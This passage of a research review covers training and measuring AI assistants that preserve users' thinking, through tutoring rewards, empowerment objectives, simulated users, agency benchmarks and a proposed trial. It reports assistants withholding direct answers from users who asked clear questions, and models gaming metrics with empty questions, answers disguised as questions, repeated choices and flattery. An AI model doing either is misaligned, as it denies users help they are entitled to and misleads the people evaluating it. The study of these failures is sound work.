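*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) replaced that test with one closer to unaided performance. After the conversation, the student gets a new version of the problem with different numbers or a different story. The tutor's words are hidden, leaving only the student's. The reward is the student's gain as a share of the possible improvement, so going from 40% to 55% correct counts as 0.25. Separate rules penalize the tutor for saying something false or giving away the solution.

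The tutor still needed those rules under the new test, even though telling the student the answer no longer helps directly. A small tutor trained without the rules gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with them. The simulated student gained about the same either way (0.23 and 0.25), so the reward did not discourage the tutor from giving away solutions. This was apparently because the student did as well after copying a solution into its own notes as after working one out.

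So rewarding later performance isn't always enough, even when it is the main thing the reward measures. The simulated student may also be a poor model of how copying affects people, since it lost almost nothing by copying, while the Turkish students who copied from a plain chatbot did worse later. The comparison used one small model and one training run per version, so the exact percentages may not replicate.

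Training also changed how the largest tutor taught. Guiding questions rose from 23% to 41% of its moves, and requests to justify an answer rose from 9% to 22%, though neither was part of the reward. But the tutor stopped asking students to work independently. Macina and colleagues explain that the benefits of withdrawing help appear over several problems, whereas each training conversation covered only one. An assistant that people use for months would need a reward based on months of use, or training could remove its habit of letting them work on their own.

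### Rewarding what the user can still bring about

Another approach is to train assistants to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions affect what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *AvE* as an alternative to having the assistant guess what the person wants.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a version called effective empowerment:

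empowerment = I(person's action now; future state)

Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. The full objective adds this up over time and gives less weight to later moments. Suppose the librarian is equally likely to choose any of four plans, and each leads to a different use of the room. If you know the choice, you can predict the outcome exactly, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant turns every choice into a coffee hour, the choice doesn't affect the outcome and empowerment is 0.

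Myers and colleagues tested the objective in a grid world with obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They also proved that it helps people reach their goals on average, but only under strong assumptions, including that people's goals are spread evenly over every possible state. The librarian's goals don't fit this assumption, because they want visitors and wouldn't benefit from being equally able to bring about states they don't want, such as a flooded reading room.

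Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, adapted the idea to language models that complete code. They reason that a person has little influence while writing predictable text, so the assistant should write that text and stop where a real decision begins. The method is simple:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a model estimate how probable the next stretch of the program is.
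3. Extend that stretch for as long as its total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write exactly that stretch and then stop.

This training method requires no ratings or simulated users. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use the trained assistant than an untrained model with a cap on the length of its suggestions. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% compared with 6.2%). Its suggestions were also about half as long, which may explain some of the preference.

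A rule that stops the assistant at decisions should let someone thinking out loud finish their own sentences, but this method may not do that in brainstorming. Predictable text is usually routine in code, but in brainstorming it is often the idea that everyone else gets. If the model assigns a high probability to "meet for a weekly coffee hour" after "Maybe retired people could", the method would train the assistant to write it. This is an objection to extending the method, since Ellis and colleagues tested only programming problems and don't claim to have shown that it works for ideas.

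Empowerment also doesn't measure the user's own ability to think. A librarian with twenty plans on the screen can bring about more outcomes than one with none, even if the first librarian has become worse at thinking of plans alone.

### Simulated users who never lose interest

Nearly all of these methods depend on simulated users. CollabLLM instructs its simulated user to be vague, make mistakes and save effort, so it isn't perfectly cooperative. But it ends the conversation only when it has what it wants or decides that the assistant can't help, never because it is tired of questions or has been interrupted.

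*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained identical assistants with different simulated users and compared them in a study with 283 people. The assistant trained with a model playing the user won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator built from real people's chat messages won 58%. In an automated test, the gap between the two trained assistants was largest for creative writing and other open-ended tasks. Using a larger model to play the user didn't help.

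This is a serious problem for results that come only from role-played users, though CollabLLM and DiscoverLLM also improved ratings from real people. Other researchers are building better simulated students. *StudentSim* (2026) trained one for chess, and a tutor that learned from it got better ratings than one that learned from GPT-5.4 playing a student. *PEARL* (2026) models students' knowledge and learning abilities separately, and rewards emotional support as well as good teaching.

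A simulator trained on real messages can learn how people type, when they get annoyed and perhaps when they leave, which would make it useful for teaching an assistant to stop asking questions. It still can't show what a person would have thought of during a pause, because messages don't record the thinking that happens between them.

### Empty questions and misplaced restraint

A model rewarded for interactivity can raise its score by asking questions that make it look engaged. CollabLLM instructed its judge to give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". Users complained that the version that was prompted but not trained asked the same things repeatedly, and one said that even the trained version asked for information they had already given.

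The best protection is to reward a question only if the answer changes something. Zhang, Knox and Choi's rule does this by favouring the direct answer when it ties with a question, and *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model with penalties for ineffective questions. When a user is thinking out loud, a developer could check whether the user's next message adds a new detail to the conversation. A model might exploit that check too, by asking for trivial details such as the colour of the chairs.

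A question can also contain the answer. Some of Dinucu-Jianu's tutors with low penalties avoided stating a solution by ending with a question like "2+3=?" An assistant could evade a rule against suggestions in the same way by asking, "Have you considered a coffee hour?"

Training an assistant to hold back can also make it hold back from users who want answers. Wu and colleagues took a version of CollabLLM trained only on coding and tested it on a separate set of questions, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%, so it responded to more than a quarter of them with a question.

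To prevent this, the training data should include many conversations in which the user wants an answer and the model is penalized for holding back, such as the librarian who writes "Just give me some options" and the user who types in fragments but needs an answer before a meeting in ten minutes. Without these examples, training won't teach the model to distinguish such users from those who are thinking out loud.

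### When everyone gets the same questions

Questions could also make users' ideas more alike. Nearly two thirds of the moves by Macina's largest tutor were guiding questions or requests for justification. The researchers didn't measure whether the questions were similar, but if one model is trained to find the question that earns the highest reward, many users will likely get the same one.

How much this matters depends on the question. If an assistant asks a thousand librarians "What has changed since last winter?", their answers should stay varied, since one might mention a bus and another a new café. Asking "Who is your target audience?" will lead them all to start planning events for an audience, even those whose problem is broken heating.

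A developer could try to reward diversity directly by measuring how much users' ideas differ from one another after they talk to the assistant. The developer would need real people with different knowledge for this, because simulated writers produced less diverse pools of ideas than real writers in Dong and Yakura's study. Nobody seems to have trained an assistant this way.

### Instructions instead of new training

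A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. A developer could write, "When someone is thinking out loud, reply briefly or ask one open question before offering ideas. If they ask for ideas, give them. Correct any error that affects their plan." These instructions take almost no effort to add, and the developer can quickly remove them if users dislike them.

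Prompting small models has had mixed results. Telling CollabLLM's original model to be proactive improved writing a little under half as much as the best training did. In Kim's experiments, a prompt about helping users discover what they want raised one model's discovery score in creative writing from 35.2% to 39.0%. It lowered another model's score in drawing from 45.6% to 40.0%, because that model mostly asked questions the simulated users couldn't answer.

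Prompts work much better with stronger models. In a test of simulated tutoring, Macina and colleagues' trained tutor was among the best when every model had a plain prompt. When the prompt explained what good tutoring involved, Claude Opus 4.8's score for pushing students to reason rigorously rose from 0.48 to 0.92, while the trained tutor's rose from 0.44 to 0.67. The prompt stated the criteria that the judge would use, which inflates the results. Even so, the trained tutor's mix of teaching moves barely changed. That consistency is useful if students try to talk a tutor out of its method, but it is a drawback if a user just wants an answer.

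Google's LearnLM team combined the two approaches. Educators had told them that good teaching varies too much for one definition, and that retraining a model for each use is impractical when the underlying models improve so quickly. According to *LearnLM* (2024), the team therefore trained the model to follow instructions about teaching:

- Each example conversation began with its own instruction describing how the tutor behaved in it. Vague instructions were counterproductive, because the model learned to ignore them.
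- Human raters then judged replies by how well they followed the instruction, and the team used those ratings for reinforcement learning. This worked significantly better than examples alone.
- The team mixed this data into the ordinary training of Gemini, Google's main model, so that the model learned to teach without losing its other abilities.

Experts who compared conversations preferred the trained model to the Gemini model it was based on, by an average of 13% on the team's scale of preference strength. Experienced tutors played the students in those conversations, so the comparison measured how good the teaching looked. *TeachLM* (2025) reports that its own team had earlier tried training on conversations with people impersonating students, but the data was too noisy to use.

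LearnLM's method also suggests a way to avoid the bias in single-reply ratings. If the conversation begins with the instruction "Let the user go first, and give ideas when they ask", the rater can see that a list of plans breaks the instruction and "Go on" follows it, without knowing what the librarian will remember three messages later. The assistant also learns to hold back in response to the instruction, so it is less likely to do so with people who never wanted it. The developer still has to decide when to give the instruction, or let the user switch it on.

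## Measuring whether the user's thinking was preserved

A developer who adds such an instruction has to find out whether it protects users' thinking. They could study transcripts to see what the assistant did, judge the ideas users ended up with, or test what users can do later without the assistant. The results can conflict, since the librarian could leave with an excellent plan that came entirely from the assistant, or with a poor plan but a much better understanding of why rooms empty out.

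Transcripts are the easiest evidence to collect and later tests are the hardest, so many researchers never run a later test. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) coded about 88 studies of AI tutors. Of these, 87.5% assessed how well the tutor taught, but only 38.6% reported a result for the learner or the task.

### Why satisfaction can't stand in for later ability

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) shows why asking users how the session went can't replace a later test. In the study, 111 people finished a game of Othello, a board game won by the player with the most discs, with help from an AI assistant that would give the best move on request. They then played two similar endgames alone. Another 100 people played all three endgames without AI.

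People with the assistant finished with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the later games, their lead shrank to a quarter of a disc, which was not statistically significant, but they rated their success in those games higher than the others did (2.95 out of 7, compared with 2.51). Within the AI group, people who did better with the assistant tended to do worse alone (a correlation of −0.31).

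Two players, whom the researchers picked as extreme cases, show how misleading a rating can be. One typed "now?" four times, won narrowly, strongly agreed that the assistant had matched their intent, and then averaged 24 discs without the assistant. The other lost badly, called the assistant unhelpful, and later tied for the best unaided score in the study.

The researchers learned more from people's messages. Those who explained their reasoning in a larger share of their messages did better later (a correlation of 0.36), and those who more often asked for the next move did worse (−0.22). Nobody assigned people to talk in these ways, so differences in attentiveness may explain both how players talked and how well they did later. They also had a definite task, unlike the librarian. The study is still good evidence that a transcript can contain information about later ability that a satisfaction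 score doesn't.

### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* is the best-known attempt to score transcripts for this purpose. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built it to test six behaviours that they think support a person's capacity to shape their own future. The table gives the average scores of the 25 models they tested.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
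| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | 33.5% |
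| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Models did most of the work of building and grading the tests:

1. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages, working from instructions, a few handwritten examples and a random sentence of context.
2. GPT-4.1 scored the candidates, and the researchers kept the best 2,000.
3. They sorted these into 500 clusters of similar messages and took the most central message from each.
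4. Each model replied once to each message, and OpenAI's o3 graded the replies by subtracting points from 10.

For "encourage learning", a reply loses seven points for giving the final answer, four for asking no guiding questions, four for leaving out necessary background, and two for not saying how to continue. A reply of "Go on" would therefore lose ten points and score zero, the same as a complete solution. This scoring is reasonable for the simulated users, who asked for guidance, but it means the test can't detect useful restraint.

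The misinformation test is closer to the librarian's situation because the simulated user doesn't ask for anything. Most models neither repeated the false claim nor mentioned it. An assistant that did the same with the librarian would not mention the nine o'clock bus.

The grades are also open to dispute. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average of several human raters was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the other raters' average was only 0.32. If people disagree this much about what supports someone's agency, a precise score can give false confidence. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage developers from treating the scores as a target.

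The tests are in English and cover only one exchange, so they can't show whether an assistant stops asking questions when the user gets tired. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and scores changed sharply between versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on social boundaries, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

### Longer conversations and newer models

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) adapted HumanAgencyBench and 25 other benchmarks to conversations of up to six turns. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, in 48,540 conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. A judge model decided whether each assistant showed a particular helpful behaviour or avoided a particular harmful one. The table shows average results.

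| Area or source of the tests | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Creativity | 80.5% | 36.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Tests adapted from HumanAgencyBench | 72.7% | 45.8% |
| Tests of cognitive offloading | 51.9% | 22.9% |

The models were good at helping people develop creative work but poor at letting learners do the learning themselves. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline pressed Claude Sonnet 5 until it wrote an entire psychology essay and called it "ready to paste in". The low figure for avoiding harm in creativity comes from only three tests.

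These figures don't show how often assistants behave this way in ordinary use, because the simulated users had instructions to push them into failing. Some of the failures are also debatable. GPT-5.6 Terra helped a user compare two jobs, then said "Turn down this offer" after the user demanded a definite answer. The benchmark counts this as taking over the decision. Terra later said it had been too certain, but an adult who has weighed the options and still wants a verdict has good reason to expect one.

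The judge model agreed with the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The experts agreed least with one another on whether an assistant had supported learning step by step, which is one of the behaviours that matter most when a user is thinking out loud.

*HAS-Bench* (2026) varies how much the human takes part in a shared task, so it could show what a person's involvement adds. By default, however, GPT-4.1 both plays the human and judges the result. Tests that run over several turns are still worth having. When Suh and colleagues compared assistants, the one trained with a simulator built from real people's messages tended to extend its lead as the conversation went on, which a single-reply test would have missed.

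Tutoring benchmarks can show very different gains from the same training, so a developer who sees only one result may misjudge what the training achieved. *OmniEdu* (2026) reports that training a 9-billion-parameter model on educational material raised its win rate for scaffolding on MathTutorBench by 61 percentage points. On TutorBench, the same model's score rose only from 45.4% to 48.2%.

Good scores for teaching don't guarantee more learning either. *StudentBench* had expert tutors compare AI lesson plans and practice problems, and scored conversations for teaching moves such as asking students to explain. Some AI tutors that ranked low on these measures still improved students' results on an unaided test as much as a human tutor did. The researchers suspect that fast replies helped by getting students to practise more. They tested students straight after the session, so they don't know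 which gains lasted.

Real students are also less cooperative than the ones in benchmarks. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) scored 9,490 chats on a scale from −1 to 1 for how far students followed the tutor's lead. Averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in four benchmark datasets, but the average was 0.30 on a university self-study platform whose chatbot was told to guide students. If an assistant's questions help only people who answer them, a benchmark full of willing students will exaggerate their value.

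### How each measure can mislead

A measure that works for checking an assistant can fail once a developer trains the assistant to score well on it. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) scored lesson plans on how well each of 25 teaching choices suited the student, then averaged the scores. They trained a smaller open model to do better on the cases where a leading model had scored worst. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but ratings by 31 educators, who didn't know which plans were which, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. The trained model had found the best choice of each type and repeated it in every activity. Similarly, an assistant trained on the average quality of its separate replies could keep repeating one good question, such as "What else have you noticed?"

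Measuring the **share of content traceable to the user** requires someone to decide where each part of an idea came from. The assistant suggested the crossword table, but only because the librarian had remembered a man who came in to do the crossword. It suggested eleven o'clock because the librarian had pasted in the bus timetable. Both details could be credited to the assistant, which suggested them, or to the librarian, who supplied the information behind them. An assistant could also raise the user's measured share by hiding its ideas in leading questions, so that the user says them first.

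**Depth of the user's elaboration.** Raters can judge how much substance a user adds, as they did in the car experiment. But talkative people add more, and trivial details such as the colour of the mugs can count as elaboration. Software that counts statements of reasoning would also treat very different messages alike. Some of Li's players asked why a move had gone wrong, while others named a move and asked if it was good. The second kind of message was far more likely than players' other reasoning to get the answer in reply.

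An assistant could increase elaboration just by prolonging the conversation. *Asking Forever* (2026) detects this by having a model check after every turn whether the assistant has fully answered the user's original question. Someone thinking out loud may not have started with a question, so it is much harder to tell when their conversation has gone on too long.

**Felt ownership.** Users can rate how much the work feels like their own in about a minute. Good help can raise both ownership and quality. *CoWriter* (2026) describes a writing assistant that guides people through the whole process and actively involves them. Its users reported more ownership, and both they and independent judges preferred its documents to those from a comparison system. But people also claim ideas that a chatbot gave them, and an assistant could encourage this by calling its own suggestion "your excellent idea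 about the coffee hour".

**Memory for the source of ideas.** Asking people a week later who came up with each idea is a useful check on those ratings. It is a poor measure of how much they thought, because someone who took every idea from the assistant and remembers doing so gets a perfect score. A note at the end of the conversation listing who came up with each idea would help the librarian and raise their score, but it wouldn't mean they had contributed more.

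**Asking the user to explain and defend an idea** comes closest to testing authorship, but a fluent speaker can defend a plan they barely understand, and the assistant could write the defence for them. An examiner could make rehearsal less useful by changing a fact: "Suppose the first bus now arrived at nine. What would you do differently?" A librarian who understands the plan can work out which parts depend on the bus.

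Embedding-based measures of idea diversity can mistake different wording for different ideas, and a pool of absurd ideas can be very diverse. An assistant could also keep the pool varied by giving each user a different ready-made plan. Researchers therefore need to measure the quality of the ideas and the users' own contributions as well as diversity.

**Unaided performance after a delay** is the most direct measure of later ability, but it needs a comparison group. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that people may do worse when they lose a useful tool even if the tool hasn't harmed them. Comparing the same people before and after isn't enough. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterwards, but other things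 may have changed over the same period.

Randomized comparisons don't always find harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the gains from AI carried over to follow-up questions that people answered without it. But those questions were about the problem they had just worked on, which is an easier test than a new problem a week later. The later problem should be one the developer hasn't seen, because an assistant could raise scores on a known test by coaching people for it.

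Several of these measures are harder to game together than one alone. Flattery may make a user feel more ownership of the ideas, but it won't help the librarian answer the question about the nine o'clock bus.

### An experiment on the three responses

No experiment described so far randomly assigns people to an assistant that supplies ideas, one that asks questions or one that holds back, and then tests them alone on a new problem after a delay. Researchers could do this with people who run a library, museum or community centre and have a room that is often empty:

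1. Everyone spends ten minutes alone on a written case about an underused building, explaining what might be wrong and what they would do.
2. Software randomly assigns each person to one of the three assistants or to an empty text box.
3. Everyone spends 25 minutes on their own empty room and writes a plan.
4. A week later, they work on a new case without any assistant, then defend their original plan and say where its ideas came from.
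5. Raters who don't know anyone's group score the plans and the answers to both cases.

All three assistants should use the same model. The one that asks questions shouldn't add facts or analogies, since these made the car experiment hard to interpret. The one that holds back should still correct errors that would ruin a plan. Participants should know in advance that their assistant may not offer ideas, so that nobody feels tricked.

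Comparing the assistants with the empty text box shows whether any of them leaves people better or worse off than working alone. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) also recommends testing the AI alone. Here, the model could write plans from the participants' initial descriptions of their rooms, and comparing those plans with the participants' own would show how much the people had added.

The researchers should choose one main outcome before they start. The best choice is the quality of people's explanations and plans for the new case, because that tests whether they can think through another problem. The required number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, each group needs:

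n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the false-positive rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The test is two-sided because the assistant could help or harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" for a similar reason, since the word implies improvement.

| Smallest effect to detect (d) | People per group | Total for four groups | People per group, corrected for three comparisons |
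|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 252 | 84 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 696 | 233 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,568 | 523 |

The last column applies if the researchers compare each assistant with the other two and use a stricter threshold to offset the added risk of a false positive. The better-designed of the two fractions experiments found a d of only 0.20, so a study with 63 people per group could easily miss a real effect. If scores on the two cases have a correlation of 0.5, adjusting for scores on the case people did at the start would reduce the required numbers by a quarter, from 174 to about 131.

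People will also drop out. If a fifth don't return after a week, the researchers must recruit about 218 per group to end up with 174. Unequal dropout between groups would be worse than a small sample, because the assistant that asks questions will look better than it is if the least motivated people abandon it.

Diversity needs its own test because each group produces only one pool of plans. The researchers could calculate the difference in diversity between two groups, then shuffle everyone's group labels thousands of times, recalculating the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Differences between the rooms will also add variety to every pool, so the researchers should repeat the test on plans for the shared case. That would also show whether an assistant's influence on the range of people's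 ideas lasts after the assistant is gone.

To show that supplying ideas is harmless, the researchers would have to decide in advance the largest loss they would consider negligible, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Finding no statistically significant difference wouldn't be enough. *StudentBench* set such a limit when comparing AI and human tutors, at a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4.09 percentage points. It found a difference of 0.58 points, with a plausible range well inside the limit.

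One session can't show what happens after months of use, so the experiment would need to continue with regular sessions to find out.

### What usage logs could add

Researchers can use logs from deployed assistants to study users they didn't recruit, working on problems they didn't choose. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) analysed chats from a course and found that more than half of the model's replies gave a complete solution and another 40.3% gave a detailed explanation. Fewer than 5% were prompts, hints or minimal replies. A developer could similarly count how often an assistant holds back when users say they are thinking out loud, and how often those users then add something new, ask for ideas or leave.

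The developer could also assign different default replies at random to users who agree to take part. With thousands of conversations, this could detect much smaller effects on behaviour than a laboratory study. Comparing users who chose for themselves is much less reliable. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute when working alone, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked, but those who asked may have found the puzzles harder to begin with.

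Logs also leave out most of what the developer wants to know. If the librarian closes the window after "Go on", they may have given up, gone to help a visitor or worked out the answer. Similarly, Neagu and colleagues note that some students who ignore a tutor's questions are avoiding work, while others have been stuck for hours and need a direct answer. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations also lacked information about what happened outside the chat. Even a finished plan wouldn't show how much of the thinking was the librarian's. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that a student who delegated an assignment and one who learned through dialogue can hand in work that looks the same.

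To measure users' later ability from logs, a developer would have to follow the same people for months and link their conversations to tests they took without the assistant. That would be a serious intrusion for people who think out loud, because they type doubts, guesses about colleagues and plans they may reject a minute later. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, because in a small town a description like "the man who came in every day to do the crossword" could identify someone who never used the assistant or agreed to the study.

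*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites earlier work on classifying conversations as evidence that researchers can study them responsibly at scale. A developer could have a model label each conversation, then delete the individual labels and keep only the totals for large groups of users. The totals would show how often the assistant interrupts people who are still thinking, but researchers couldn't use them to link anyone's conversations to their later ability. Studying that link requires volunteers, who may type more carefully when they know that researchers will read their conversations, and may do less of the unguarded thinking that the study is about.
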